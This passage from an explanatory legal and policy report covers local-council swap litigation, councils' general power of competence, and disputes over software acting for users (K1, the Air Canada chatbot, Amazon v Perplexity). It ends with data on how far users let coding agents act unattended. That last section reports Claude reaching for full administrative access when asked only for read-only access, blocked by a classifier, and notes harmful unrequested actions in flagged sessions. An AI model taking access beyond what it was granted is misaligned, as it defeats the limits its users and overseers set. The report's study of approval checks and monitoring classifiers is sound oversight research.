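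The limit also applied to swaps that councils used to borrow outside central government's controls. In the House of Lords' *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), Lord Goff noted that swaps with upfront payments, like Islington's, attracted councils whose local tax rates the government had capped. A council got cash to spend at once and repaid it later, without the controls on ordinary loans. Enforcing such a swap would have let the council and the bank together defeat Parliament's limits.

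The banks complained that they could not have known the councils lacked the power to make these contracts. The Bank of England reported that nobody had expressed doubts about councils' powers until 1987, about five years after councils entered the market. Banks had asked for and received assurances that the councils could validly make the contracts. The Bank of England also objected that the result was arbitrary, because a careful council that had gained from its swaps would have to return the gains, while Hammersmith, which had behaved worst, escaped an enormous loss.

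This complaint is strongest for ordinary hedges. If the three judges of the Court of Appeal thought them lawful, a bank's lawyer could hardly be blamed for thinking so too. The complaint is weaker for Hammersmith's trading, which the banks conceded was unlawful. A bank on the other side of so many one-way bets had some warning that they weren't hedges. An assurance from the council didn't help a bank much, because a body can't acquire a power by telling others that it has it.

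Parliament could have protected both groups better, and had already done so for lenders. On the day of the judgment, a minister, Baroness Blatch, explained that anyone who lent money to a council was entitled to repayment without having to ask whether it had power to borrow (Hansard, 1991). Swap counterparties had no such protection. The banks pressed for a law to validate their contracts retrospectively, but by May the government had decided not to change the parties' existing obligations (Hansard, 1991, written answer).

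### Certificates for long contracts

*Hazell* left open whether a council could escape a contract it had made for an improper purpose, if it had power to make contracts of that type. In company law, *Rolled Steel* protected outsiders who had honestly made such a contract with a company. The Court of Appeal refused to extend this protection to outsiders dealing with councils in *Credit Suisse v. Allerdale* (1996). Allerdale council had set up a company to build a swimming pool and holiday flats, and had guaranteed the company's bank loan. The company failed, and the bank could not enforce the guarantee because the council had used it to get round limits on its own borrowing.

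The decision worried firms that were about to build schools and hospitals under long contracts with public bodies. A builder might spend years on a school and then learn that the council never had the power to order it. Parliament responded with the Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997, which creates a *safe harbour*, a procedure that protects an outsider who follows it.

The council signs a certificate that describes the contract and its purpose and names the statute that empowers the council to make it. The contract must be intended to last at least five years and provide assets or services for the council's functions. Loans that finance such a contract can also qualify. The council must issue the certificate within six weeks, with the other party's consent. Under section 2, the law then treats the council as having had the power and used it properly, even if the certificate is wrong.

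Residents and auditors can still challenge the contract, because section 5 allows a court to find it unlawful in judicial review or audit proceedings. If the court sets the contract aside, the contractor receives the compensation the parties agreed in advance. If they agreed none, section 7 gives the contractor damages as though the council had broken a valid contract.

This divides risk better than a choice between enforcing the contract and declaring it void, but it covers only some of the contracts councils sign. Short contracts do not qualify for a certificate, and a stand-alone interest rate swap probably wouldn't either, because it provides no asset or service to the council.

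### The power to do what an individual can do

Parliament then widened councils' powers with the Local Government Act 2000, which let them do anything they thought likely to promote the economic, social or environmental well-being of their areas. Councils used this power less than ministers had hoped. *Localism Bill* (2011), the Department for Communities and Local Government's official assessment of the next reform, added that a recent court judgment had cast doubt on the power's scope. In that case the Court of Appeal had held that the power did not let London councils insure one another through a company they had set up together.

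Section 1 of the Localism Act 2011, published online as *Local authority's general power of competence* (2024), instead gives an English council "power to do anything that individuals generally may do". "Individuals" here means adults with full legal capacity. The council may do things unlike anything councils or other public bodies already do. It may act outside its area, for a commercial purpose or not, and it doesn't have to show that residents benefit.

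The old starting point was that a council needed a statute to permit an act. Now it may act unless a statute stops it, which makes its position look much like that of a company with unrestricted objects. Sections 2 to 4 keep several limits, however:

- **Existing statutes.** A council cannot use the general power to escape an express restriction in earlier legislation. If an older power overlaps with the general one, conditions on the older power still apply to that overlap. Later Acts can add restrictions too.
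- **Charges.** A council may charge for a service under the general power only if it has no statutory duty to provide the service and the customer agrees to receive it. Taking one year with another, its charges must not exceed its costs.
- **Trading.** If a council acts for a commercial purpose, it must do so through a company, which can make a profit.

Councils also remain bound by the ordinary rules of public law. They must act for proper purposes, reach reasonable decisions and consider the interests of the people who pay for those decisions, whereas an individual may gamble away his savings for no good reason. Councils can't use the general power to levy taxes, because individuals can't levy taxes.

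These rules probably reverse the result in *Hazell* for a prudent swap. The Lords had found that councils had no implied power to make swaps, but no statute had expressly banned them, so there seems to be no ban for section 2 to preserve. In *Interest rate swaps*, Waller and Dorling make the case for a Plymouth City Council swap that converted variable interest into fixed. They cite the official explanatory notes to the *Localism Act 2011* (2011), which invite councils to use the power in innovative ways. They also contrast Plymouth, which was reducing its risk, with Hammersmith, which was trading.

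They also explain why this may not satisfy a bank. The chief executive of CIPFA, the public sector accountancy body, said publicly that Plymouth had acted outside its powers. Banks' lawyers still want to see a power that names swaps, and they often ask the same of companies, although company law no longer requires it.

### Thurrock's bonds and Woking's towers

Two councils later lost far more than Hammersmith had stood to lose. Thurrock, east of London, owed about £1.5 billion by 2022. It had borrowed heavily from other councils, usually for short periods, and put much of the money into bonds and similar investments. About £655 million went to businesses connected with one group of solar farms. In December 2022 its finance director issued a section 114 notice, a formal warning that a council cannot balance its budget. The budget gap for that year was about £470 million, including an expected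 £275 million of investment losses.

Woking, a much smaller council in Surrey, owed nearly £2 billion by 2023, most of it to the Public Works Loan Board. The council had lent the money to companies it owned or partly owned, mainly for a town-centre development of residential towers, shops and a hotel. In June 2023 it issued its own section 114 notice, forecasting a deficit of £1.2 billion against core funding of £16 million for the year.

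The legal history suggests that the general power was not to blame for the two disasters, although both followed it. Thurrock and Woking both borrowed under section 1 of the Local Government Act 2003, which lets a council borrow for any purpose relevant to its functions or for the prudent management of its finances. Section 12 gives a matching power to invest, the natural legal basis for Thurrock's bonds. Woking had set up its first trading company, ThamesWey, in 1999. The general power could support its later dealings with its companies, and may have made officers more confident about them, but Woking was already operating through companies before Parliament passed the 2011 Act.

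The 2003 Act had also removed the control that would have mattered most, the requirement that councils get central government's approval to borrow. Since April 2004 each council has set its own borrowing limit, taking into account a professional code on what it can afford. In the terms of the bakery example, ministers had replaced a limit by amount with a standard of conduct. An old-fashioned limit on powers would not have made up for the lost control, because councils could lawfully lend money and buy bonds.

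The official inspectors mostly criticised how the councils had used their powers. The government appointed Essex County Council to inspect Thurrock, and Essex's 2023 report found serious failures by both political leaders and senior managers. The finance director had wide delegated authority over the investments, councillors did not scrutinise the investments effectively, and the council responded poorly to challenge. The May 2023 review of Woking found that the council had borrowed out of all proportion to its size and had too little commercial expertise to oversee its companies.

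Both councils had also set aside too little to repay their debts. English councils must charge a sum called *minimum revenue provision* to their budgets each year, so that today's taxpayers bear part of the cost of long-term borrowing. To repay £1 billion evenly over 40 years, a council must set aside £25 million a year, which is more than Woking's core funding. A proper charge would have shown early on that Woking could not afford its plans, but without it the investments looked profitable.

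The lenders had little reason to look closely, because section 6 of the 2003 Act does not require a lender to check whether a council has power to borrow and protects the lender if the council does not. Residents therefore bore much of the loss that banks would have borne under *Hazell*. Both councils cut services and obtained permission to raise council tax by almost 10 percent in a single year.

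### The return of borrowing limits

The government had started to tighten the rules before either council collapsed. According to the National Audit Office, councils had spent about £6.6 billion on commercial property in the three years to March 2019, often with cheap loans from the Public Works Loan Board. In guidance from 2018, the government told councils not to borrow purely to profit from investing the money, but they only had to have regard to the guidance, and Thurrock continued to borrow for this purpose.

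In November 2020 the Treasury changed the terms of Public Works Loan Board loans. A council must now submit three years of spending plans, and its finance director must confirm that they include no purchase of investment assets primarily for yield. If they include one, the council cannot borrow from the Board except to refinance existing debt. For example, a council that plans to buy a distant shopping centre for the rent cannot borrow from the Board to build a school, even if it would buy the shopping centre with other money.

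This is a limit by purpose, but the Treasury made it easier to enforce than the phrase "safeguard principal" in the Swedish fund's guidelines. A lender with good reason to care checks the council's published plan against it before any money moves. The limit still leaves room for argument, because a council can describe a shopping centre as regeneration. It also doesn't apply to loans from other councils, which had financed much of Thurrock's investment. CIPFA closed part of that gap in December 2021 by telling councils, in a revised code, not to borrow from any lender to invest primarily for financial return.

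The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 lets ministers intervene when measures of a council's debt or investments show too much risk. They can order the council to limit its borrowing or sell assets. New regulations in 2024 also made it harder for councils to leave debts out when calculating minimum revenue provision.

Parliament has not restored the rule in *Hazell*. English councils still had the general power in 2026, as did councils in Wales and Northern Ireland under their own legislation. The House of Commons Library's *The General Power of Competence* (2021) describes that legislation. In July 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the power to regional authorities. The new restrictions limit how much councils borrow and what they borrow for. They came too late to stop Woking from building up debts so far beyond its means that in October 2025 the government agreed in principle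 to repay £500 million of them.

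## Software that acts under a mandate: the K1 trading account and the Air Canada chatbot

Human officers made Hammersmith's swaps, so the council's auditor could ask what they knew and who had allowed the swaps. When software places a trade or answers a customer, a court has to decide whose act it was before deciding whether the act stayed within a limit. That problem arose over an investment account traded with a system called K1, and again over Air Canada's chatbot.

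### A mandate that ruled out human judgement

In March 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, had lunch in Dubai with Raffaele Costa, who sold investment funds. Costa said his firm, Tyndaris, would soon offer to manage money entirely with AI. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) uses court filings to reconstruct what happened next, so its account rests on what the parties alleged, not on a court's findings.

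The Austrian company 42.cx had developed K1, which searched news and social media for signs of investors' mood, used them to predict the price of American share-index futures (contracts whose value follows the index), and sent orders to a broker. Tyndaris signed an agreement with Li's investment company, MMWWVWM (VWM). Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), written by lawyers who had read both sides' pleadings, reports that investment decisions were to rest solely on K1's signals, because VWM wanted no human intervention that might bring in emotion or bias.

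This term limited who could make the decision and ruled out the manager's own staff, whereas most investment guidelines limit what a manager may buy.

The account reached US$2.5 billion, of which US$250 million was Li's cash and the rest was borrowed from Citigroup. A 1 percent loss on the full amount would have cost him 10 percent of his own money. The account also had a *stop-loss*, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses when prices fall.

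On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would rise, and ordered US$1.5 billion of futures on it. Then official figures showed that inflation had risen faster than expected, and the index dropped. The position hit its 1.4 percent stop-loss and the account lost US$20.5 million, about 8 percent of Li's cash. The index recovered within hours. Li's lawyers called the stop-loss threshold "crude and inappropriate".

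### Who chose 1.4 percent?

Li said Costa had told him that K1 would set a suitable stop-loss each day based on market conditions such as volatility. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that people would set the level. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, said K1 could not have set the stop-loss because his company had designed K1 only to produce sentiment signals, and Tyndaris decided how to act on them. Simmons & Simmons describe stop-losses set by K1 as part of the background to the case, but whether K1 set them was in dispute.

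A simple model shows why the method mattered. Suppose the index moves at random during the day with no overall trend, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of its daily change, in percent. The chance that it touches a level 1.4 percent below its starting point at some time that day is roughly:

2 × Φ(−1.4 / *σ*)

On a calm day, with *σ* at 0.5, the chance is about 0.5 percent. It rises to 16 percent when *σ* is 1 and to 35 percent when *σ* is 1.5. A fixed threshold that closes almost no positions in a quiet market would close about one in three in a turbulent market, such as that of February 2018.

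Li's preferred method, an adjustable stop-loss, would not clearly have been safer. In a turbulent market it triggers less often than a fixed one, but each sale loses more. To keep the chance of a sale at 16 percent when *σ* is 1.5, the threshold would have to widen to 2.1 percent, and a sale at that level would have lost about US$31.5 million on a position of this size.

If an employee picked 1.4 percent, a court could ask whether a competent manager would have done so. If K1 picked it, the court could ask how well Tyndaris had tested K1 and whether it had described the system accurately. Tyndaris would be the defendant in either case, and the court would not need to decide what K1 had authority to do.

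The parties also disagreed about the sales pitch. Li said he had expected K1 to trade at the best times of day, but it made at most one trade, in the morning. Costa's lawyers replied that Costa had described more frequent trading as a goal for later. Li's lawyers alleged that Costa had linked K1's technicians to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Mattes told reporters that none of his scientific advisers had worked on Deep Blue.

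VWM demanded a halt to trading after losing a total of about US$22 million. Tyndaris then sued for about US$3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The pleadings also covered whether Tyndaris had acted as a prudent professional manager and how much human intervention was appropriate.

That last issue was awkward for both sides. A manager who saw the inflation figures and overrode the stop-loss might have saved the client money, but the client had asked him not to intervene. In the Swedish pension case, Mr Justice Blair treated the bank's authority and its duty of care as separate questions. On the same approach, Tyndaris could have followed K1's signals exactly, as the mandate required, and still have been careless in relying on them.

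The High Court in London was due to hear the case in mid-2020 unless the parties settled. Both published accounts date from 2019, and it is unclear how the case ended, so the dispute over the stop-loss can't serve as a precedent for either side.

### A refund that the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to another page of the site, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

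Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. The tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing.

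Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that Air Canada considered the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

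The defence would have failed even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, because a principal is generally liable for what an agent tells customers within his actual or apparent authority. But Rivers did not decide the case on agency. He found *negligent misrepresentation*, which required Moffatt to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
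- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

The first followed from the relationship between a company and its customer. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also rejected its suggestion that Moffatt should have checked the other page, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

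Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. That was C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to be the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare with taxes and charges. (The ticket figures in the decision actually give C$670.88. Two slips of C$10 each went in the airline's favour.)

Moffatt won on negligence, which depends on fault, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might escape liability for a rare wrong answer. Under apparent authority, Air Canada would have been bound by a human clerk's promise of the refund however carefully it had trained the clerk. The decision therefore gives customers less than agency law might have, and as a small-claims decision it does not bind other courts.

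### Why a program is not a legal agent

American law reaches a similar view of software through its definition of a person. Under section 1.01 of the *Restatement (Third)*, both principal and agent must be persons. Section 1.04 defines a person as an individual, an organisation, a government body or any other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Under comment e to that section, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and at present it is an *instrumentality*, or tool, of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user's legal position is the same as if any other tool had failed.

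Because K1 was not a "person", it could not accept an obligation to VWM, and VWM could not have recovered any money from it. The words "at present" leave room for change, since a legislature could give some program the capacity to hold rights and owe debts.

American law on electronic contracts nevertheless uses the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, applies it to a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. A program can also form a contract with an individual. According to the official comments, the program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results.

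The drafters foresaw that software might learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions. They left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, published a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in 2024 that countries may choose to enact. It attributes an automated system's action by whatever method the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

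Suppose the bakery owner lets a program order her sugar. She wants it to spend at most £500 per order but forgets to enter the limit in the settings, and it orders £5,000 worth from a mill that has never dealt with her. If a human buyer had exceeded the same limit, the mill would have had to show that she had done something to suggest he had authority. With the program, the mill can treat the order as her own act. Under the model law, she would avoid being bound only if she could not reasonably have expected such an order and the mill knew, or should have known, that she could not. The mill might well have thought £5,000 was an ordinary bulk purchase.

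Treating software as a tool can therefore bind its user more tightly than agency law binds a principal. A principal may be free of a contract if the agent exceeded his authority, but a user cannot rely on this defence because a tool has no authority to exceed. The user's remaining way out of the contract is usually the law of mistake, which raises the problem of whose mind to examine.

In *B2C2 v. Quoine*, a Singapore court had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. Simmons & Simmons report that the judge found the program "largely deterministic" and looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of it. The programmer had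 not known that these trades would occur, so the defence failed. The Court of Appeal upheld the result by a majority in 2020.

That method suits a program that follows fixed rules. A court has much less to examine when the software's behaviour comes from training, because no programmer wrote the part that set the price. The UNCITRAL rule avoids some of this difficulty because it is based on what the parties could have expected when they dealt with each other.

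### Borrowing the rules without the status

Several writers accept that AI agents are not legal agents but want to use agency law as a guide to designing and regulating them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it mainly to identify problems. Like the bakery owner's human buyer, an AI agent may know things that its user doesn't, may have to exercise discretion under a vague instruction, and may not serve the user's interests loyally.

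Kolt argues that the usual remedies work less well on software. A commission or the threat of dismissal can influence a human buyer, but an AI agent has no salary to lose. An owner can review a buyer's orders at the end of the week, but an AI agent may place thousands in an hour for reasons nobody can reconstruct. He concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to make their conduct visible and settle who is liable for it.

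Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about control. They argue that the way programs interact already constrains AI agents, perhaps better than legal rules constrain people. For example, a supplier's ordering system accepts only certain kinds of request, so an agent connected to it can't make a promise that the system has no field for.

Their comparison is most useful on implied authority. An AI agent told to book a trip might need to create an account, accept terms or share a passport number, and its user probably thought about none of these. A human agent would have to judge what the user wanted. Software engineers can grant each of these powers separately, so that the program has to stop and request any that are missing. That removes much of the guesswork, but it has the same problem Sitkoff identified with long instructions, which is that nobody can list every step in advance. A user who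 has to approve each step will also be tempted to approve everything.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked digital credentials that would let outsiders verify an AI agent's authority. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, a delegation credential, records what the user has authorised the agent to do and for how long. A website could check the signatures before accepting an order. The credentials build on the standards that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another.

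*Autonomy Under Law*, a 2026 proposal, also relies on a record of what an AI agent may do. This record most resembles a power of attorney, because an outsider can read both the powers granted and their limits. If there had been such a record, Watteau could have checked it before he supplied the cigars, and it would have been fair to hold him to the limit the brewers had set.

A recorded scope of authority works best when it lists acts and amounts, which a machine can compare with an order. An instruction such as "keep the business supplied" is much harder to check. Blair thought "safeguard principal" too vague to define a bank's powers, and a website could not interpret such a phrase any better in a fraction of a second. A valid record also doesn't make a decision good, since K1's order for US$1.5 billion of futures could have passed every check of its credentials.

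### Duties, debts and the developer

The first objection to using agency law this way is that much of its protection comes from the agent's duties, and software owes none. If a human agent exploits a gap in his instructions for his own benefit, the principal can sue him and recover the profit. A developer can train an AI agent to avoid such conduct, but if the training fails, the user has no claim against the program.

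The best reply is to place the duties on a person. A firm that manages money with an AI system still owes its client reasonable care, as VWM argued of Tyndaris. This works well when the user has hired a firm to run the software, but less well when he runs a general-purpose program himself under terms that disclaim the developer's responsibility for the results.

An AI agent also has no assets, so an outsider could not claim against it as he could against a human agent who lacked authority. This objection is weaker than it looks, because many human agents can't pay either. Humble ran a beerhouse, and Watteau pursued the brewers for that reason. What an outsider needs is a solvent person who is liable, and the tool rule provides one whenever the user has money. (Some writers would go further and give an AI system a legal entity limited to a stated purpose.)

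The objection that an AI agent also serves its developer is harder to answer. The user gives it a task, but the developer trained it, wrote its standing instructions and may change both overnight. A shopping assistant's developer might, for example, earn a commission from one sugar mill. If the assistant favours that mill, the bakery owner may never find out, and she has no employee to question.

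Under agency law, an agent who serves two principals must tell each of them about the other, disclose the facts that might affect their judgement, deal fairly with both and get their consent. A developer could follow those rules by disclosing its commissions and letting the user refuse them. But to require this, a court would have to find a duty that the developer owes, perhaps under its contract with the user, consumer law or a new statute, because calling the program an agent doesn't create one.

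The Air Canada chatbot acted only for the airline, and Moffatt was the third party. When a customer sends her own AI agent to such a website, each side has a program acting for it, and the website's owner may not want the customer's agent there.

### Whether a user can send an AI agent where the owner objects

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its built-in assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, search for products and place orders. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), sent on 31 October, told Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of the store and to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued a few days later.

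Perplexity called the case a "bald attempt" to keep Comet away from Amazon's customers because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against entering computers without authorisation, and a similar California law.

Its best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held there that a website's owner can withdraw an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords. On that reasoning, the company needs the owner's permission to enter the site as well as the user's permission to act for her. Ordinary agency law supports the same conclusion, since a shopper who authorises a friend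 to buy her groceries can't oblige the shop to admit him.

Judge Maxine Chesney accepted Amazon's argument in March 2026. She found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (Courthouse News, *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*), and ordered Perplexity to stay out. The order was on hold while Perplexity appealed.

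On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted it. The judges held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, because its customers had done so through their own computers. They did not decide that a user's permission overrides the owner's objection. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

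This is the same view of software as in comment e, and here it helped the developer. Because the assistant was a tool, the only visitor was a customer with an Amazon account. If the assistant had been a separate person acting for the user, Amazon could have argued that it needed its own permission, as Power Ventures did.

The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the evidence before it. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, or rule out that a developer might control an AI agent closely enough to count as the one gaining access. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments appear with McCarthy's, expects courts to look more closely at what a developer does to help its users. Nobody has yet defined the point at which the developer becomes the legally relevant actor.

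Users are in a weaker position than Perplexity because, if they are the ones entering the site, they are also the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms. The court added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through those terms. Goldman worries that people could incur liability by accident if every website made its own rules about software, but also thinks that Amazon had made its objection clear and that website owners need some power to keep intruders out.

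Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, accused Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation could matter a good deal because the August ruling depended on users reaching Amazon through their own computers.

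Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent breached the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Muse launched, Meta said that it can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon needs no court order for this kind of block, but the block works only while Amazon can recognise the software.

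Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the case but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). For now, Perplexity probably doesn't break the federal hacking law when a user in the Ninth Circuit sends Comet's assistant to Amazon, but no court has held that the user's permission overrides Amazon's objection.

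## How far AI agents are allowed to act in 2025 and 2026

In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the appeal court treated an AI agent as its user's tool. Whatever an agent's legal status, its users and developers decide what it may do by choosing its settings and writing its instructions. Measuring three things separately helps show whether they have relaxed these limits.

Suppose the bakery owner uses an AI agent to order supplies. She can word its task narrowly or broadly. She can require her approval for every order, only for large orders, or for none. She can also decide how long it works before she checks what it has done. She can set each of these limits separately. A broad instruction such as "Keep the business supplied" gives the agent little freedom if she has to approve every order.

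The best evidence is about coding agents, which write and change software, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them. Users and developers have clearly relaxed approval requirements. The longest unattended runs got longer in late 2025 and then shortened somewhat. Little evidence shows whether users word tasks more broadly than before.

### Ability and permission

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely cited measure called a *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5.

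This figure measures how hard a task the model can do. It doesn't mean that the model ran for five hours or that anyone allowed it to. METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real-world consequences. A model's time horizon can double without any user relaxing a limit, just as a buyer who could run the whole bakery may have authority only to buy one van.

Anthropic nevertheless concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. That is plausible, but a time horizon can't show how large the gap is, because it measures how long tasks take people, while Anthropic's usage figures measure how long the software runs. Users also have good reason to keep checking the work of a model that fails half of the tasks that take a person five hours.

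### How often a person must approve an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time of the February 2026 study, its default settings required the user to approve each action, though users could turn this off.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and had fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. At 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic thinks users came to trust the agent with experience, though it says some may simply have changed the default setting to suit their preferences.

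The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more willing than others to skip approvals from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had replaced approval with active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight. Monitoring is also a weaker check than approval in one respect, because approval lets a user refuse a harmful action before it happens, while a user who is monitoring can interrupt only once the agent is already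 working.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Large organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action instead of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for its Pro, Max and Team plans.

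Anthropic justified the change by arguing that approval had become a habit. Its figures on this count different things, so they don't form a trend:

| What Anthropic counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requests that users accepted | Requests | 97% |
| Sessions that began with permission checks bypassed | Interactive sessions | 25% |
| Users who had ever bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | Users | 62% |
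| Users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval, June 2026 | Active command-line users | 49.5% |

Nearly all the rules in the last row allowed almost any command. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, the clearest sign that users were relaxing limits before Anthropic changed the default.

Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so the 97 percent figure isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. Users did reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presented.

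An experiment gives better evidence that people stop reading approval requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

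Anthropic was evaluating a product it sells, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. People probably pay more attention when they could lose their own work. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only about 41 percent, less than half the share the classifier caught.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm, and people who used auto mode may have differed from those who didn't.

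Auto mode gives an agent more freedom than it has when the user approves every action, but less than it has when the user turns all the checks off. The classifier ignores rules that would let almost any command through, and Anthropic designed it never to approve certain acts, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to do any of these.

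In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt. A reasonable human agent would not have thought the request implied such a power, any more than authority to buy a book implied authority to sign away the buyer's legal claims.

### How long agents work unattended

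The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds in Anthropic's February study and had changed little over the preceding months. Only the very longest turns had grown, with the 99.9th percentile rising from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

It then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users used the agent differently. People may also have returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

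Turn length is only a rough guide to how much freedom a user gives, because it also depends on the model's speed and the difficulty of the job. Turn length rose steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that greater model ability was not the only cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Outside companies may have had a different experience, since these users work for the developer.

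The study ended before auto mode became the default. Anthropic says auto mode lets Claude work for longer stretches, but it published no new turn lengths in its August announcement.

In a later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic noted that the share of projects with coding agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. More people using agents could explain this growth, even if every user kept the strictest settings.

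### How broadly users word their tasks

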